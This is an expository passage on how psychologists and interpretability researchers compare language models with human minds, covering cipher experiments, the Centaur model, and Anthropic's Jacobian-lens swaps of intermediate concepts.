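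Some of Sripada's evidence comes from memory research, Shiffrin's own field. When people recall a list of words, they remember the first and last ones best, and recalling one word tends to bring back its neighbors, especially the next one. Sripada said that LLMs show the same effects with words in a prompt. But an LLM, unlike a person, still has access to the whole list, so the same pattern could have different causes.

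Sripada also sees a resemblance in design. Cognitive scientists have long modeled the mind as a production system, which consists of a store holding the current state and a large set of if-then rules that respond to it. A tea-making robot, for example, might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it". It would then know what to do even if someone dropped ice into the kettle. LLMs compute in a series of layers, and each layer keeps the state x that it receives and adds a change that depends on it:

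x_(L+1) = x_L + f(x_L)

Attention supplies part of that change, and Sripada likens its weighting of earlier tokens to a graded if-then rule.

Sripada acknowledged that engineers built the running state into the design, so the models did not learn it. He also pointed out that production systems can express any computable function. That weakens his argument, because two systems could share this general form and still carry out very different computations.

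Sripada's best evidence is an experiment from his own laboratory on Gemma 2B, a small model that had learned only to predict text. The prompt states that a crayon is red and then asks for its color, but a rule at the beginning may swap red and blue. To follow the rule, the model has to override its habitual answer, much as people do in the Stroop task when they name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Sripada reported that the model used different pathways for the habit and the rule. Making the rule very long weakened the rule pathway and affected the model specifically when habit and rule disagreed. This is better evidence than a matching score because the researchers changed part of the process itself and saw the effect they expected.

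He attributes the resemblance largely to prediction, which many cognitive scientists also consider central to the human mind. He also draws on Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins's hypothesis that hard problems have fewer workable solutions than easy ones, so that different systems trained on hard problems tend to converge.

Sripada estimated that a child may need about 100 million tokens of language to become fluent, while an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, at least a thousand times as many. He called this difference an embarrassment for his position, but replied that two minds can end up with much the same contents even if one took far longer to acquire them. For Mitchell and Krakauer, though, needing little data is part of what makes human understanding distinctive, so the difference would matter more to them.

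### Where Shiffrin stands

Shiffrin and Mitchell's commentary is about how GPT-3 reaches its answers. They discuss its responses to the vignettes but do not judge whether it understands them. They are concerned instead with researchers' understanding of LLMs, which they consider badly lacking. They also think LLMs' abilities might change people's conception of intelligence, but that is very different from Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion of new kinds of understanding.

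Sripada could welcome the commentary's suggestion that people and LLMs both use correlations in their experience, and his opponents could welcome the doubt expressed there that GPT-3 reasons explicitly. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) describes the commentary as a discussion of the challenges of using psychological methods on AI models and the pitfalls of interpreting the results, and doesn't cite it for either view.

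Shiffrin also co-wrote the article by Binz and colleagues, an 18-author paper in which Bender and Schulz disagreed. Schulz's group, which includes Binz, compares LLMs to knowledgeable research assistants who sometimes make mistakes. Bender's group objects that people can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them, while LLMs are tools that merely produce errors. A third group, led by the psychologist Marco Marelli, also considers LLMs tools and writes that they do not introspect, think about their own thinking or hold values as people do. The fourth group, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, argues that AI systems lack the point of view that people have.

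None of these positions can safely be attributed to Shiffrin. The published article lists the contributors to each of the four groups' statements, and he is not among them. His only listed contributions are helping to write the paper and, like all the authors, reviewing and editing the groups' statements.

Unlike the published article, the preprint, *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), names Shiffrin in Marelli's group, both for the main statement and for the reply that contains the sentence about introspection. It does not list him among the people who drafted the text. The published article does not explain the change. The preprint is some evidence that Shiffrin was willing to put his name to that sentence in 2023, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. The sentence also does not settle whether language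 models understand, since a system might understand a sentence without being able to examine its own thinking.

Botvinick and Gershman's statement changed too. In the preprint, they imagined AI systems that "in some sense understand aspects of nature" without making that understanding available to people. In the published version, the systems "successfully model aspects of nature".

### What the models of 2026 change

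The models discussed in these early arguments were far weaker than current ones. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a computer-checked version of the proof. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time.

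The training data could not have contained the proof of an open conjecture, and a proof checker does not accept an argument just because it contains the right words. The result therefore undercuts the view that LLMs succeed on hard problems only by recalling answers or exploiting shortcuts. It also counts against a strong reading of Farrell and colleagues' claim that large models are least accurate in novel situations, although a new proof may still combine familiar techniques. The long tasks make it harder to deny that these systems are agents in the everyday sense of pursuing a goal through many steps, but people still choose the goal.

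Browning and LeCun's prediction is harder to judge because it concerned systems trained on language alone, as did the item in the 2022 survey. Developers now also train models by rewarding successful answers, often with images among the data. The argument about tickles is unaffected, because proving a theorem does not require having felt a tickle. A correct proof also doesn't show whether a model is Sripada's cousin or an alien intelligence, since either might find one. To tell which, researchers would need to know how the model arrived at the proof, which is what Shiffrin and Mitchell wanted to know about GPT-3's answers.

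## What psychological experiments can and cannot show about a model's workings

Psychologists who infer a mental process from people's errors assume that their participants all have the same kind of mind, though they seldom need to say so. For example, the usual explanation of people's error in the Linda problem is that they judge by resemblance, since Linda sounds like a feminist. This explanation is credible because people judge by resemblance in many other experiments, and what is true of one group of people is probably true of the next.

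GPT-3 made the same error, but those other experiments did not test GPT-3, and the error alone is compatible with three explanations. GPT-3 may have relied on resemblance too, reproduced an answer from a discussion of the problem in its training data, or favored the phrase that better fitted the description as a piece of text.

### Same answer, different process

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps by which it solves it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register and a shopper with a pencil solve the same problem when they total a bill, but the register adds in binary and the shopper works column by column. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when the same problem can be solved in different ways. *On the use of foundation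 models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason why matching behavior can make people and models look more alike than they are.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that tests designed for people also tend to exaggerate how much models resemble people. Many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones, so an accurate model will give the same answers as accurate people, however it works. A test built around human mistakes may miss mistakes that people don't make. Binz and Schulz found GPT-3's odd choice on the card problem, for instance, only because they changed the order of the cards.

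Shah and colleagues recommend concentrating on the conditions where rival theories make different predictions, because a model can fit the data well overall and still fail there. Even a close fit leaves some doubt about how the model works. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* sets a demanding standard for calling a system human-like, which includes matching people's errors, their uncertainty and the differences between individuals, but it acknowledges that a system could meet this standard with entirely non-human internal representations.

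### Contamination

To avoid contamination, Binz and Schulz had a program write new problems. This protects against memorized answers but not against a familiar type of problem. A new round of the spaceship game has new numbers, but the game's rules and the strategies people use appear in many published papers.

McCoy and colleagues tested language models on common tasks and on rare or invented versions that were no more complex. In Pig Latin, a children's code, "main" becomes "ainmay". In Boar Etruscan, a variant the researchers invented, it becomes "ainmuv". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were all much better at putting sentences into Pig Latin than into Boar Etruscan. They had presumably learned something tied to the familiar ending, not only a general rule for moving letters.

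However, a lower score on an unfamiliar version doesn't prove that a model was reciting. People also do better at what they have practiced. Researchers therefore need to know how much worse people do on the same new version, but McCoy and colleagues did not test any people.

### Wording and task demands

A model's answers can change with the wording and format of a question, and some models generally tend to say yes. Researchers can vary the wording, as Binz and Schulz did, to see whether a result holds. If it doesn't, they still have to decide which version reflects the model's ability. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment with gambles in which LLMs chose almost perfectly rationally if they wrote out their reasoning first. Without written reasoning, their choices were erratic and sometimes didn't depend on the probabilities at all. The same models produced both results, so a statement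 about how an LLM chooses between gambles has to specify the conditions.

Researchers can also avoid relying on the model's stated answer. One alternative is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a token is to the model, given the text before it:

surprisal = −log P(token | preceding text)

If the correct answer has a lower surprisal than the wrong ones, the model assigns it a higher probability, regardless of what it outputs when prompted with the question. But surprisal also depends on context, and its values differ considerably between models.

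Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning or ask it how it reached its answer, but Shah and colleagues warn that such accounts can misrepresent what led to the answer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026, with colleagues). Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that an LLM's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. People also invent explanations for their own behavior, so psychologists have long treated such reports with caution.

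Sometimes a model has an ability but fails a test of it because the test also requires something else, as with the models that did the wrong n-back task. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that such extra demands hide the abilities of smaller models in particular. For example, a small model may fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, yet give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Researchers can remove the extra demand, or give the model practice and clearer instructions. But help can also supply what is being tested. Hu and Lewis, for example, supplied the rehearsal when they told their models to list the recent letters. If the experiment compares models with people, the people should get the same help.

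A comparison between a model and people can also misrepresent the people. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, 117 people answered questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, their answers matched the official ones only 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, the match was 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on that test would have answered quite differently from the people who took it.

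### Predicting errors from training

McCoy and colleagues did not start from human psychology. They asked what kinds of error one should expect from a system whose main training was to predict the next word of internet text. Suppose that such a system has to decode a message. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a possible answer depends on two things:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

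The first factor is how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. With a simple cipher, only one answer fits, so its likelihood as text should make no difference. But if the model's estimate of the fit is slightly uncertain, several answers remain possible and the one that is more likely as text has an advantage.

GPT-4 made this kind of error when decoding the message "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". It wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". This could happen if, for example, the coded letters favored "chanted" by three to one but "changed" was ten times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds would then favor "changed" by ten to three.

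The main cipher experiment used rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13 percent when it was a jumble, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

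The size of the shift mattered even more. GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3 percent on every other shift. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and people online use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. When GPT-4 failed, it often produced a well-known quotation. It once turned a message about a professor who had founded a newspaper into "To be or not to be". Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so it probably had a more general method, but it too was unusually good at 13.

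The researchers tested five models on 11 tasks and found that probability affected the results throughout. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly 97 percent of the time but 29 letters only 17 percent, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step on the ciphers raised its accuracy, but it still did better with common shifts and ordinary sentences.

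*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeats some of these tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better than the earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was probable text. o1 is now two years old, and accuracy can reveal this bias only if a model still makes errors. A current model that decoded every message correctly might have lost the bias, or might still have it but be good enough to overcome it.

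These experiments are more informative about LLMs than the vignettes were, because the researchers predicted the errors from a known fact about the models and then found them. But the experiments do not identify the mechanism. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of sentences, and people also find probable sentences easier to process. The researchers suspect people would be less affected, because people can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply one method to every shift. Shiffrin and Mitchell had drawn much the same contrast. Shiffrin edited the paper for PNAS, but that doesn't mean he endorsed its conclusions.

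### Centaur

In his next large project, Binz took the opposite approach and trained a language model to behave like people. He and his colleagues described the result, Centaur, in *Nature* in July 2025. According to The New York Times (2025), they started with Llama, a downloadable model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million responses from more than 60,000 volunteers in 160 psychological experiments.

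Centaur predicted responses that the researchers had held back from its training. It also performed well when they replaced the spaceships in the treasure game with a flying carpet, and it gave humanlike answers to logical reasoning questions, which were not in its additional training. In another experiment, volunteers watched two players in games similar to rock, paper, scissors. The volunteers could learn to predict people's moves but struggled with moves generated by an equation, and so did Centaur. Ilia Sucholutsky, a computer scientist at New York University, said that Centaur did significantly better than classical cognitive models.

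Other researchers doubted that this explained anything. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, objected that the team had not built Centaur from a theory of cognition, and called prediction "a red herring" in this context. Gary Lupyan, another cognitive scientist, said the goal was understanding. Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hoped it could serve as a benchmark for theories.

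Binz's reply gives Centaur a useful but limited role. If Centaur predicts people's choices between gambles better than a theory does, the choices must contain some regularity that the theory misses, but Centaur does not reveal what it is. Shiffrin's memory model REM, by contrast, attributes errors to particular steps, such as copying a feature incorrectly, and psychologists can test each step separately.

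Shah and colleagues mention Centaur as an example of the broad coverage that makes a lucky fit less likely. This breadth is a good reason to think Centaur has captured something general about human behavior. But its resemblance to people is weak evidence that it works as they do, because its training rewarded that resemblance regardless of how the model achieved it.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

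Researchers can change a single step in a language model's processing and see what happens to the answer, which they cannot do with a person. Anthropic's interpretability team did this with several Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it continued with "8". The model could have reached this same answer by working out that the animal was a spider and then recalling how many legs spiders have, or by using a learned association that links web-spinning and legs directly to the number eight.

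The experiment had three steps. First, the researchers needed a way of finding words that the model had in some sense available but did not write. They measured how a small change at layer L in the running state h, to which each layer adds, affects the final state, both for that token and for later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

J_L = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_L

This matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian, so the team named the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens gives a direction v in the running state that tends to make the model produce that token now or later.

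Second, they applied the lens to the middle layers while the model processed the sentence. "Spider" appeared strongly, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. This result alone showed only a correlation, because the model might have represented "spider" without using it.

Third, they exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the running state and left everything else (r) alone:

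before: h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + r

after: h = b·v_spider + a·v_ant + r

The model now answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. If it had gone straight from webs to eight, the exchange should not have changed the answer.

One other possible explanation was that the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8", and the direction for "ant" some of "6", so the researchers had unwittingly swapped the answers. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth in the network. But swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number.

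On 50 of these two-step prompts, the exchange produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the lens, which can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token. A failed exchange is therefore not good evidence that the model skipped the intermediate step.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the content that the lens picks out the J-space. About 25 of its directions are usually active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the running state. The model can use the same content for several purposes. For example, changing "France" to "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

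Other computations bypass the J-space. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. After they removed the most active J-space content, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step problems fell to nearly zero. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less if it could write out its steps, which fits the idea that written notes can replace what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

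The model could also do a calculation on request without writing it out. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. This resembles what Atkinson and Shiffrin called a control process, except that the researchers chose the strategy. Shiffrin and Mitchell doubted that GPT-3 could do this kind of silent manipulation, but the model tested here was five years newer.

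The swaps are strong evidence about particular intermediate steps, but it is less clear what the J-space is as a whole. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derived which features the lens tends to detect and explained some of the earlier results, without taking a position on whether those features form a workspace. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, distinguishes the J-space from the model's actual cognitive space, which the J-space may only approximate. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights, so those findings are not unique to Claude.

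### Using the methods together

The spider experiment was partly behavioral, since the researchers judged the exchange by the model's answer. Ku and colleagues argue for combining all three kinds of evidence. The task a developer trained a model to do suggests where it will fail, behavioral experiments test those predictions and narrow down the possible processes, and studies of the model's internals can check whether a proposed process takes place.

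Researchers could study Wason's card problem in this way. Because the problem is famous, a model will probably do better on the standard version than on one with an unusual rule, and a program could generate many unusual versions with the cards in every order. If the model still chose correctly, researchers could look for concepts such as "vowel" and "odd" in its middle layers, replace "odd" with "even", and see whether it chose different cards. If the model was choosing by position, the replacement should not change its choice.

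Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outside researchers can often study only the models' behavior. Shah and colleagues also caution that the parts of a network do not correspond neatly to psychological constructs such as working memory. A researcher looking for such a construct inside a model must first decide what would count as finding it.

Some researchers think that psychological constructs are the wrong place to start. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* argues that a concept borrowed from another field brings related ideas with it, some of which may be false of LLMs. Its clearest example is the personality questionnaire. Someone who agrees that they enjoy parties is drawing on parties they have been to, but an LLM has been to none, so the same answer from an LLM cannot mean the same thing. An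 experimental task assumes less, because it requires only that the system respond measurably to different conditions. The paper recommends studying how LLMs build their own kind of understanding from text instead of cataloging their human traits.

McCoy and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers first describe the model in terms of what shaped it, and then ask how it resembles a person and how it differs. Their cipher tests support this order, since few psychologists would have thought to test whether someone who can shift letters by 13 places can also shift them by 12.

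The J-space research is a good counterexample because it began with a human concept. Gurnee and colleagues took their predictions from global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Several predictions were correct. The theory was useful because it led to experiments that could have failed, and the researchers reported where the model differed from people. Human working memory usually holds three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space's 25 or so active directions may amount to only about six distinct ideas, which is not far from the human figure. But the model can use attention to retrieve its earlier internal states without loss, so it has much less need to hold information in working memory.
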